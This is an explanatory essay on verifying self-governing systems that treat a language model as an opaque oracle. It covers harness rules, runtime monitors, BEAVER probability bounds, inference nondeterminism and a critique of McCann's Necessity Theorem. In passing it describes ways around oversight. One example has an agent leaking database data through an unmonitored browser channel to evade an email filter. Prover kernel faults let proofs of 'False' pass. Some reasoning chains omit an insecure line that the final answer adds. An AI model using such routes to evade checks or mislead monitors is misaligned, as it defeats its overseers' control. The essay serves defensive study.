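# Treating a learned component as a black-box oracle in verified self-governing systems

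## Verified self-governing systems and their learned parts

A self-governing system is a computer system that applies its own rules to decide which actions proposed by its components take effect. It is verified when its builders can produce a formal proof about those rules. One of the components may be a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to respond to text with text. The model is an opaque component, meaning that the surrounding system cannot determine its input-output behaviour before running it, for whatever reason. Proofs about these systems usually treat the model as an oracle, a black box that may return anything and whose inner workings the proof does not use.

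### Proof, specification and trusted base

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. Unlike testing, which covers only some inputs, a proof covers every input, including the odd cases that nobody thought to test, as Kleppmann notes in *Prediction* (2025). People write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean that checks each step against the rules of logic.

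The best-known product of this work is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the innermost program of a computer, which controls what all the others can reach. According to Kleppmann, verifying its 8,700 lines of C code had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle as of 2009. The effort required may be falling fast. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and then proved the code correct.

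Making proofs easier to produce does not make the specification correct. The seL4 project says that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", so it still tests verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers intended.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the world. Its trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the real system. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor, roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as its makers describe. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in its verified code since it completed that proof in 2009, but over the same period it found small defects in every class of code and assumption that the proof leaves out. This is the project's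 own record, but the pattern is what one would expect. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar case, in which testing a verified version of zlib with generated inputs revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran.

The proof assistant belongs to the trusted base too. Its designers keep the kernel, which checks the proofs, as small as they can, and Kleppmann thinks it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past it. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) gives some reason to soften that claim. It describes a fault in Rocq up to version 9.2.0. If a section of a development switched off a consistency check for its own use, the check stayed off in the kernel after the section ended, although Rocq reported it as on. A user could then prove "False", from which every other statement follows. The OSV entry gave no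 fix in August, but a Red Hat ticket by Vasilev (2026), closed on 6 October, lists packages of version 9.3.0 as the repair.

On 22 July, the Lean project fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it fixed another six days later (Lean 2026). Either fault let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted. An honest author is unlikely to trigger such a fault by accident, so the advice in seL4's list to worry about the assumptions before the prover still seems sound for honest authors. It is less reassuring when an AI system writes the proofs and gains by having them accepted.

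### Rules that decide which effects take place

The software company Mashin sells a system that fits the definition of a self-governing system closely, and its researcher Alan McCann has published a series of proofs about it. As *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026), one of his papers, describes the design, the steps of a workflow cannot act on the outside world at all. A step can only return a directive, a piece of data that describes an effect it requests. A single interpreter then takes each directive through a check of trust and a check of permission, and keeps a record. The central property reads

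□ ∀d. (effect_performed(d) → governance_checked(d))

where d stands for any directive and the box means "at every moment of the run". In words: whenever the system performs an effect, it has checked that effect. The arrow runs one way only, so a check need not lead to an effect, and a refusal breaks nothing.

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) says that developers using the common agent frameworks LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGPT add permission checks and logging by hand at each point, so a single forgotten check leaves a hole. His design depends instead on complete mediation, the condition that every action with an outside effect passes through the check. He argues that this separates his system from ordinary monitoring software, which engineers add to a finished system and which captures only part of what it does. The argument holds only if the condition is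 met, and McCann lists the absence of hidden effects among his proofs' assumptions.

Suppose that a language model draws up a plan, the system stores it, and a later step sends it to an outside service. The interpreter can establish that this workflow may store data and may call that service, but not that the plan is any good. McCann expressly leaves that question out. His proofs cover which operations a program may perform, and do not address whether a model's output is harmful, biased or false. Readers who hear that someone has "verified" an AI system can easily miss that it may still carry out a bad plan.

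### The payment account

A small example makes it possible to state these things exactly. A language model proposes payments from an account that holds between 0 and 10 units of money. A harness, the ordinary program that calls the model, carries out or refuses what the model proposes. Each round runs as follows:

1. The model proposes a payment of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. Text that the harness cannot read as one of these amounts counts as 0.
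2. The harness decides whether the payment takes effect.
3. The bank may then debit 2 units, or nothing.
4. At the end of the round the account receives 2 units, up to the cap of 10. Any excess disappears.

The balance must never fall below zero, at any point of any round.

With a balance of 7 and a proposal of 3, the harness pays and leaves 4, the bank debits 2 and leaves 2, and the credit brings the balance back to 4. With a balance of 5 and a proposal of 4, the payment leaves 1, and if the bank debits 2, the balance falls to −1. The credit raises it to 1 before the round closes, so an end-of-round statement would not show that the account had broken the rule. The harness must accept or reject each proposal before the bank's action is known. A shield, which is a runtime check computed from a model of the environment, determines which proposals the harness must reject at each balance.

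The rule does not restrict who receives the money, so a harness could pay forged invoices for years while keeping the balance above zero, and a proof of the rule would still be valid.

### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of actions a system performs in one run. Computer scientists sort requirements on traces into two classes by what it takes to violate them.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation of it shows in a finite trace. An example is "the balance never falls below zero." The round that began with 5 units violates this property in three steps (payment, debit, a balance of −1), and no later credit can undo the violation.

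A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Suppose the model's payments settle invoices, and the requirement is "every invoice is eventually paid". An invoice still unpaid after a thousand rounds does not violate it, because the harness might pay in the next round. Only an endless run in which an invoice is never paid would violate it, and nobody can observe an entire endless run. Adding a deadline, as in "the harness pays every invoice within 30 rounds", makes the requirement a safety property, because a violation can be observed after 30 rounds without payment.

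Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, one usually looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. To prove liveness, one must show that progress cannot stall forever, typically by finding a quantity that shrinks but cannot shrink indefinitely.

Safety alone is easy to achieve. A system that "just sits there and does nothing", as the newsletter Computer Things puts it, satisfies every safety property. The account is slightly more complicated because the bank also moves money. The bank takes at most 2 units a round and the credit replaces them, so if the account starts at 10 and the harness refuses every proposal, the balance ends every round at 10 but no invoice is ever paid.

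In the formal model in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026), a refused directive sends the program into a silent endless loop, so the refused effect cannot occur and the run never finishes. McCann describes this as trading liveness for safety. The account has a further difficulty that no refusal rule can fix, because a harness that can only carry out or refuse proposals has nothing to pay if the model proposes 0 in every round.

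### Before the run and during it

Static analysis establishes facts about a program without running it, and a formal proof about the harness is one example. The proof has to cover all five amounts the model might propose, both choices open to the bank, and every balance the account can reach from its starting balance. Other facts, such as the model having just proposed 4 units with 5 in the account, are available to the harness only during a run, when the model's reply arrives.

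Runtime verification uses monitors to check a system's actions as it runs. A monitor may also be able to stop the run. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, discusses this approach alongside the older practice of verifying a system before deployment, and describes several roles for language models. A model may help write the specification or assist the monitor with predictions. When the model itself is being supervised, the paper treats it as an opaque component and uses monitors to supervise its outputs.

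A verified self-governing system uses both kinds of fact. The harness checks the model's actual proposal during the run. Before the run, we can prove that this check will lead the harness to keep the balance at zero or above whatever the model proposes, without having to predict the model's reply.

### Other things called oracles

In a proof, an oracle stands in for a component that answers queries and whose inner workings the proof does not use. McCann's model places no constraints on the replies, so the theorems must hold for every reply the component could give, and the oracle does not have to be trusted. In everyday use, however, the word suggests a source of privileged truth, and at least three related uses in computing lean towards that meaning.

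A test oracle is the part of a software test that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and to confirm that this is correct, the test needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. For most real programs, the correct output is hard to determine, which testers call the oracle problem. A language model can now write a test oracle or act as one, and just over half of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed describe oracles that judge outputs without a specification.

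The word "oracle" can mean something that only supplies answers, as in a proof, or something that judges them, as in testing. The same paper may well use both senses. McCann models calls to a language model as oracle queries and later says that his formal specification "serves as an oracle", meaning that he compared the running software with it on more than 70,000 random inputs and treated any disagreement as a fault in either the software or the specification.

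On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement, an oracle is a service that brings in data from outside. A contract that exchanges two currencies needs the exchange rate, which the ledger cannot measure, and acts on whatever rate the oracle supplies. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, explains that this remains a weak point because cryptography can show that nobody altered the rate in transit but not that the rate was true. A proof that works only if the rate is right includes the rate's supplier in its trusted base, which a proof avoids by letting its oracle return anything.

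Finally, writers on AI safety use "oracle" for an AI system that its builders restrict to answering questions, in the hope that it will do less harm if it takes no actions. An oracle in a proof has no such restriction. The component it stands for may propose any action; the language model in the payment example, for instance, proposes to spend money in every round.

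## In what senses a component is opaque

A component counts as opaque when its behaviour is unknown to the surrounding system, whatever the reason. People who claim that nobody can determine a language model's behaviour statically may have any of five reasons in mind, and they often conflate several. *Watchdogs and Oracles*, for instance, describes language models as stochastic, continually updated and opaque in their reasoning, and concludes that formal verification before deployment is impractical. These are separate difficulties with different remedies, and at least one of them does not affect a deployed language model.

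| Why the behaviour is unknown before the run | What would remove the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Undecidable: no algorithm answers the question for every program | Asking about one program, or a restricted class of programs |
| Too costly: an algorithm exists for this component, but nobody can afford to run it | A faster method, a smaller component or a narrower question |
| Withheld: the owner keeps the code or the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) secret | Access, or a check that the owner runs |
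| Unspecified: nobody can write the requirement down exactly | An exact requirement, usually a narrower one |
| Unrepeatable: the same input does not always give the same output | Control over the random numbers and the arithmetic |

### Undecidable questions

A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, in every case. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that does this across all programs for any non-trivial question about what they do. For one fixed program and one yes-or-no question, a correct algorithm always exists, because either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct. The hard part is finding out which. The seL4 verification did not require a method that works on all programs, because it covered a single kernel.

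Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, also have an undecidability result. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads a text and returns a verdict on it, accepts any input at all. Many verification tasks reduce to this question. For example, checking that an encoder accepts only texts in which a value follows every key means checking whether it accepts any text in which a key has no value after it.

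Sälzer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the question for a class of encoders common in theoretical work. This holds even if the precision of the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The question becomes decidable if the inputs have a maximum length, or if the encoder stores every number in a fixed number of bits. Deployed language models have both limits, so undecidability is a poor reason for calling them opaque.

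### Outputs of bounded length

A deployed model also stops writing at some maximum length, which makes its possible outputs finite in number. Suppose that it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words from which it composes text, and that every output is exactly 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible outputs is

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

In principle, one could check every output and settle any decidable question about the set, such as whether some output contains a particular account number. But a machine that had checked 10^18 outputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

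If outputs have a maximum length, enumeration can work in principle even when the policy is undecidable in general. Take a policy that forbids any output that would ever delete a file when run as a program. No algorithm can apply this policy to programs of every length. But Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that the outputs up to any given length form a finite list. Some finite table therefore has the right verdict for each of them, and a program that looks up the table is an exact decider.

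Amer and colleagues also prove that, although an exact decider exists for every length bound, no algorithm can produce it from the bound. If one could, we could decide whether any output satisfies the policy by measuring the output's length, producing the decider for that length and running it. But the policy is undecidable. They add that this does not show that the decider for any particular system is missing or computationally demanding.

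The payment account avoids the problem because its harness maps each of the 10^5,000 possible replies to one of five amounts, so the proof only has to cover those five. Much of the practical value of treating a model as a black box comes from this kind of reduction.

### The cost of an exact answer

For questions about the model itself, the more serious obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer them. In a common type of network, each unit outputs either zero or the value it received. If we fix which units output zero, the whole network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 such units has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of zero and nonzero units. Good verifiers rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

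The results for transformers are at least as discouraging. Sälzer and colleagues study whether a transformer encoder accepts any input. They show that this question is NP-complete when inputs have a maximum length and the size of the problem grows in step with that length. Anyone can quickly check an accepted input, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the maximum length is written in binary, so that a few digits can stand for a very long input, the question is complete for the much harder class NEXPTIME. With fixed-width arithmetic and no limit on length, it is decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for every encoder.

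Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, reach an even higher complexity class. They use a different idealisation, in which each position attends to exactly one other position, and prove that two basic problems are EXPSPACE-complete: deciding whether a transformer accepts any input, and deciding whether two transformers accept the same inputs. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve either in less than doubly exponential time. The problems are this hard because a transformer of size polynomial in N can count up to 2^(2^N), and the shortest input it accepts may be about that long. For N = 10, that is already about 10^308.

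These worst-case results show that for some transformers every fast method fails, but they don't show whether a particular trained network is one of them. Even in practice, according to Sälzer and colleagues, the existing methods for verifying safety properties of transformers are all incomplete, meaning that they can fail to prove something true. Many of the methods used for verification and interpretation are also unsound, they write, so a positive verdict may be wrong.

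### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

The best counter-example to the view that language models are wholly opaque is BEAVER, a verifier that Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe. It takes one prompt, one model and one decidable requirement, and computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the model's response meets the requirement. The limits come from the model's own probabilities and involve no sampling. (The BEAVER paper calls the program that tests the requirement an "oracle", in the testers' sense. "Checker" is clearer here.)

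A language model writes one token at a time. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a response s made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, given the prompt p, is the product

μ(s) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

and the quantity BEAVER bounds is the sum of μ(s) over all the complete responses that meet the requirement. It proceeds as follows:

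1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1. The lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1.
2. Pick the most probable response that is still unresolved.
3. If it is complete, run the checker on it. If it passes, add its probability to the lower limit; if it fails, subtract its probability from the upper limit.
4. If it is incomplete, run one forward pass and put each of its one-token extensions among the unresolved responses.
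5. Return to step 2, and stop when no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

The true probability lies between the limits after every step, so the procedure can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no procedure of this type reaches a given tolerance with fewer forward passes.

In BEAVER's worked example, a user asks a toy model for a command that lists all files, and the checker rejects anything containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. After eight forward passes, BEAVER has found three acceptable responses, `ls -la` (0.30), `ls` (0.18) and `echo ~` (0.10), and one unacceptable response, `rm -rf /home` (0.09). The probability of an acceptable response is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. The remaining 0.33 belongs to unresolved responses, none of them more probable than the tolerance of 0.08.

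The experiments used five models with published weights, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, and three tasks. In the first, the model could leak a real email address from Enron's files. In the second, it completed C or C++ code from the point just before a line known to be insecure, and in the third it continued a sentence likely to draw out toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which included instructions designed to provoke a violation. The researchers called a prompt risky if BEAVER could show that the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9, safe if it could show that it was at least 0.9, and open otherwise.

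| Model | Leaked addresses (risky / safe / open) | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxic text (risky / safe / open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
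| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds on the address task. On toxicity, it showed that 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as a verifier that sampled random responses did, with fewer than a quarter of the forward passes. These results are proved facts about models with tens of billions of parameters, which most discussions of black boxes would not lead a reader to expect.

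The questions were small, however, with responses ending after 16 tokens on the address task and 32 on the others. Even so, between 40% and 54% of the code prompts remained unresolved. Making the tolerance ten times finer requires five to seven times as many forward passes. On the code task with Qwen3-4B, tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average from about 220 passes per prompt to about 6,100, and 99 of the 300 prompts were still unresolved.

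Each result also holds for only one prompt, whereas the payment harness sends a new prompt every round. A probability is also a weak premise for a rule that must never fail. If we know only that each reply has at least a 0.99 chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 replies in a row are acceptable could be as low as about 1 in 20,000. Probabilistic contracts let proofs use such premises, but the conclusions are then probabilistic too.

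### Withheld weights

BEAVER needs the model's probabilities for the next token, so customers cannot run it on a model they can reach only through its owner's online service, although the owner still could. Whether a component is opaque in this sense therefore depends on who runs the check. The owner can remedy this by publishing the weights, so that customers can repeat the computation themselves, as Wadhwa and colleagues propose, or by running the check itself, in which case customers must trust its report.

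An owner who keeps the weights can also change the model or how it runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a warning by OpenAI that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI offers a "system_fingerprint" field to help customers track such changes. A fact proved about last month's weights may not hold for this month's, so a proof that relies on it must also establish which weights are running.

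Access removes only the secrecy. Anyone can download Llama-3.3-70B, and BEAVER still left 120 of its 300 code prompts open.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

The owner of the payment account presumably wants the model to make sensible payments. Proving that it does would require an exact definition of "sensible", and nobody has one. Even if we knew everything about the model, including its reply to every prompt, we could not prove that it meets a requirement we can't state exactly.

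The usual remedy is to substitute a narrower property. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they use the checkers from existing benchmarks. Code counts as insecure if it matches one of 64 patterns. Text counts as toxic if Detoxify, a separate learned classifier, scores the response or any opening part of it at 0.5 or more. BEAVER's bounds are therefore exact statements about Detoxify's scores, and an insult that Detoxify misses counts as acceptable.

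Another option is to state the requirement in terms of actions, which are easier to describe exactly, as the rule about the balance does. The harness can enforce that rule without determining whether a payment is sensible, but the owner's original wish remains unmet.

### Different outputs from the same input

Language models normally choose each token by a random draw from the probabilities they compute. A program can make these draws repeatable by starting its random-number generator from the same seed each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, but on most services the same prompt can still give different outputs, contrary to what many engineers assume.

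This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A service processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order of addition to suit the batch's size. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the variation arises mainly because batch size changes with the service's moment-to-moment load. The company rejects the more common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) states that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch, but customers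 can't choose which batch their requests join. A customer's output can therefore depend on what other customers ask at the same time.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B by comparing the top-scoring token at 32,640 steps when a text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 320 steps (about 1%) in the 16-bit format bfloat16, at 45 steps in a more precise 16-bit format, and at none with 32-bit numbers. Rerunning the same text alone never changed a token, so ordinary run-to-run noise does not explain the changes.

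In a related run of theirs, every change occurred where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. But a single changed token can alter the rest of an answer, and a change becomes more likely as the answer gets longer. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one change. On a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a model's answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

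Tests can easily miss this. With texts of 512 tokens, the scores were identical at every batch size the researchers tried, but with 384 tokens, more than half the steps showed some difference in batches of 8 or 16. An engineer who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that the service was repeatable.

Above temperature zero, the same rounding shifts the probabilities the model samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the shifts matter for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and are negligible near 0 and 1. Such variation also affects BEAVER. Wadhwa and colleagues mention run-to-run variation in the probabilities as one reason why two of their runs classified a few prompts differently. BEAVER's limits therefore strictly hold only for the probabilities the server returned during a given run.

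Of the five difficulties, this one has the most straightforward engineering remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software whose arithmetic routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say that such routines take about twice as long, and that 32-bit numbers need about twice the memory and computation. They tried to avoid this overhead by training the model to prefer its first choice more clearly. The training reduced the share of differing answers only from 53.8% to 38.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, so it is no substitute where exact repetition matters.

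Repeatability does not make a model predictable, since one still has to run it once to learn what it will do. A proof that allows the oracle to return anything does not need the model to be repeatable. The harness must not assume that it is, so it has to check the actual reply it acts on. If the payment harness called the model once to inspect its proposal and again, with the same prompt, to get the payment to carry out, it might approve 3 units and pay 4.

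Proofs about the network itself depend on the arithmetic more directly. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their results assume a fixed order of evaluation, because rounding can make even a single sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. Anyone who proved a fact about a transformer under one order would have to recheck it for each other order the server might use.

### What interpretability research adds

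Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network. One of their tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from the network's internal activity, such as whether a statement the network is processing is true. If such tools worked well enough, a model might stop being a black box even if nobody enumerated its outputs.

Amer and colleagues accept that probes provide evidence about particular systems, but warn against treating it as a general guarantee. A deception detector that has succeeded on every known example may still miss a form of deception that nobody anticipated. The problem is one of logic as well as accuracy, because a proof about all runs needs premises that hold in all runs, and a success rate on a test set describes only the test set.

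Suppose researchers find a signal inside the payment model that has been high every time the model proposed 4 units. To use this in a proof, they would have to show that for every possible prompt, a low signal means a proposal of 3 or less. That is a verification problem about the network, with the difficulties already described. Sälzer and colleagues make the same point about formal explanations: certifying that a set of suspicious words always makes a spam filter reject a message means showing that the filter accepts no message containing them all, which is another case of their acceptance question. Insight into the network could still suggest a narrower statement that is easier to prove, but researchers would still have to prove it.

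Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but the answer does not always follow the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task from two reasoning models and used BEAVER to bound what the model would answer after each chain. On the toxicity task, a risky answer followed only 5.8% of one model's decisions to refuse and 3.0% of the other's. On the code task, the checker passed the draft code in 49 of one model's chains, but the answer was provably risky after 11 of them (22%). For the other model, the answer was provably risky after 80 of the 164 chains whose draft code passed (49%).

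In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft in the model's chain of thought stopped before the dangerous line, and the final answer added that line without contradicting the draft. A reader of the chain would have seen nothing wrong because the dangerous line was not in it.

A harness can use an unproven partial insight if the rule refers only to what the harness measures. For example, it could read the internal signal in each round and refuse every payment while the signal is high. We could then prove that no payment takes effect while the signal is high, whatever the signal means. We would still need experiments to find out whether this stops any bad payments.

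## Whether a self-governing system must contain an opaque component

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann argues that any system that has to make semantic judgements, such as whether an output is correct or a policy appropriate, must contain an opaque component, whatever engineers invent later. He calls this the Necessity Theorem. If he is right, the builder of such a system cannot avoid the difficulties described so far by leaving out the language model and accepting a less capable system.

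McCann works for Mashin, whose system has a place for such a component. He proved the theorem only on paper, so no proof assistant has checked it. His conclusion calls all four of his "Laws of Governed Intelligence", including this theorem, machine-checked, but the accompanying table correctly marks this one as a paper proof. The proof depends on Rice's theorem.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published his theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do. A property is extensional if it depends only on what a program returns for each input, including whether it returns anything at all. "Sometimes returns a number above 4" is extensional, and "is at most 100 lines long" is not. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem is:

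For any non-trivial extensional property, no algorithm determines correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The proof starts from the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose that we had a checker for the property "sometimes returns a number above 4", and wanted to know whether a program A stops on an input i. We could write a new program T that does the following:

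1. Receive an input n.
2. Run A on i and discard the result.
3. Return 5.

If A stops on i, T returns 5 for every input and has the property. If A runs forever on i, T never returns and lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker on T to find out whether A stops on i, for any A and i, so the checker can't exist.

The same construction works for every non-trivial extensional property. We assume that a program which never returns anything lacks the property (if such a program has the property, we use the opposite property instead). We then pick a program B that has the property and have step 3 return whatever B returns for n. The proof needs B to exist, because if no program had the property, an algorithm that always printed "no" would always be right.

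The theorem rules out only exact tests that work for all programs. A tool may still reject every bad program if we let it reject some good ones too.

### Checking actions instead of programs

McCann makes his best use of the theorem in *The Two Boundaries* (2026), which separates the effects a system can produce from the effects its rules cover. Where the two sets differ, the system has abilities that no rule covers, or rules for abilities it does not have, which he calls "theater". In his example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent fetches sensitive data from the database, encodes it in a web address and opens the address in the browser, which the filter does not check. The filter also searches email subjects for credit card numbers, which the agent cannot obtain.

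If a policy allows some programs and forbids others, no algorithm can examine every program an agent might write in a general-purpose language and admit exactly those whose effects would comply. This follows from Rice's theorem, because compliance depends only on a program's output if we count its effects as part of that output. McCann would instead check each directive a program issues, without examining the program itself.

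McCann (2026) explains in *Intent-Driven Computing* that Rice's theorem does not affect this check, because a directive is a finite piece of data and each rule in the policy is a test that always finishes. In the payment account, the check only has to calculate whether a payment of 4 from a balance of 5 leaves enough for a debit of 2, not whether a program will ever overdraw. He concedes that the decidability of such tests is "trivially true" and that the hard part is complete mediation.

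This argument is sound for the case McCann states, arbitrary programs in an unrestricted language, and he allows that a restricted language may make advance checks possible. But he then stretches the theorem to cover filters that judge one output at a time and models that criticise and revise their own answers. Judging a finished piece of text is a different task from determining what an arbitrary program does on every input. McCann partly recognises this when he writes that filters "sidestep" the theorem. His remaining complaint, that nobody can define "harmful" exactly, is a real difficulty, but it comes from the lack of a specification and not from Rice's theorem.

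McCann's machine-checked result in *Effect-Transparent Governance*, "governance cannot decide halting", is also narrower than its name might suggest. He gives two small programs that begin with the same kind of memory operation, but one stops and the other loops forever. A check based only on the kind of operation can't tell them apart. The proof covers only this weak kind of check, and McCann cites Rice for the general result.

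### The Necessity Theorem, step by step

McCann uses the name REASON for the step at which a workflow calls a language model. His theorem is that "no computable function can replace" the component behind this step in all cases, where a computable function is one that some program computes. The proof runs as follows:

1. The component accepts any text and returns text. A replacement would be a computable function that responds adequately to every prompt.
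2. Let C be the property of answering every factual question about the world correctly.
3. C is extensional, because it depends only on the answers.
4. C is non-trivial. A function that always answers "yes" lacks it, since it gets "Is 2+2=5?" wrong.
5. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary computable function has C.
6. Suppose that some computable function f could replace the component for all tasks. Then f has C, yet no algorithm can verify that it does. Moreover, f could determine whether any other program has C, by simulating the program on test inputs and judging the outputs, and step 5 rules this out.
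7. So f does not exist, and the opaque component is necessary. Adding any finite number of computable parts to the system would not change this.

McCann answers several objections in advance. He agrees that his own system checks only the form of directives, but replies that the theorem concerns semantic judgement. A critic might also say that his architecture restricts programs enough that Rice's theorem no longer applies. He answers that semantic tasks relate outputs to the outside world, and that no restriction on programs makes such tasks decidable, "because the world is not a formal system". He repeats step 3 in response to doubts that C is extensional.

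He also grants that someone could build a system that sends every effect through a check and has no opaque component, but he maintains that it could not judge its own outputs correctly.

That concession means that self-governing systems in general need not contain an opaque component. We could replace the language model in the payment account with a few lines of code that propose to pay the oldest invoice whenever the balance allows. The harness would still apply its rules to each proposal, and we could work out every proposal in advance. This doesn't settle the narrower claim about systems that make semantic judgements.

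Step 4 is incomplete because it does not show that C is non-trivial, which requires one computable function that has C and one that lacks it. McCann mentions a lookup table for a finite set of questions, but such a table is right only about those questions. In the same paragraph, he says that no computable function has C. If so, C is trivial among computable functions, the algorithm that always prints "no" decides it, and Rice's theorem does not apply.

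The first half of step 6 conflates a class of programs with one of its members. Many programs compute the square of a number, although no algorithm can recognise all of them. Undecidability does not prevent a particular program from having a property, or someone from proving that it does.

The argument can be repaired as a proof by contradiction. Assume that f exists. Then C is non-trivial, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm decides it. But if "does this program have property C?" counts as a factual question, f must answer it correctly for every program, which would make f such an algorithm. (Running the program on test inputs, as McCann suggests, would not decide C, because no finite set of tests covers every prompt.) A shorter proof does not need Rice's theorem. If the factual questions include "does program A stop on input i?", then f would solve the halting problem, which no computable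 function can do.

The repaired argument is valid, but it rules out too much for McCann's purpose. It applies to every computable component, transparent or opaque, and he grants that language models are computable. A language model therefore can't answer every question about halting either, so adding one does not give the system the ability that the theorem shows it lacks.

Excluding questions about programs does not show that an opaque component is necessary either. If the prompts have a maximum length and each question has a right answer, a finite lookup table could again answer them all, and such a table is computable and easy to analyse. But nobody could write that table, and builders probably use learned models because nobody knows how to write an analysable program that summarises a contract or drafts a reply to a customer. This is a strong reason, but it describes the present state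 of engineering, and no theorem guarantees that it will last.

### The fallback to architectural opacity

On McCann's account, a system needs a component with "architectural opacity", meaning that the system calling it cannot statically determine its input-output behaviour. He argues that a system that could fully analyse its own REASON component could decide non-trivial semantic properties, "which is impossible". He retreats from the strongest reading of the theorem, writing that it does not require an oracle in the sense of computability theory, a device that answers questions no program can answer.

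No method can completely analyze every program, but the seL4 proof did not need one that could. McCann's own survey of related work includes two more verified programs: CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, and CertiKOS, a kernel that runs several tasks at once. A system with a fixed component might likewise come with a complete analysis of that component. If the component is a large language model, the obstacle is the amount of work the analysis would take.

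Part of the claim holds. McCann's guarantee is supposed to apply whatever component fills the model's role, so that an owner can install a better model without changing the architecture. If such a system accepts any program as a replacement, then by Rice's theorem no static test can always finish, admit every replacement that behaves as required, and reject all others. The system's builders can reject some good components, accept only components written in a restricted language, or require a proof with each one. They can also skip the test and treat every replacement as a black box.

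### Gates for self-updates

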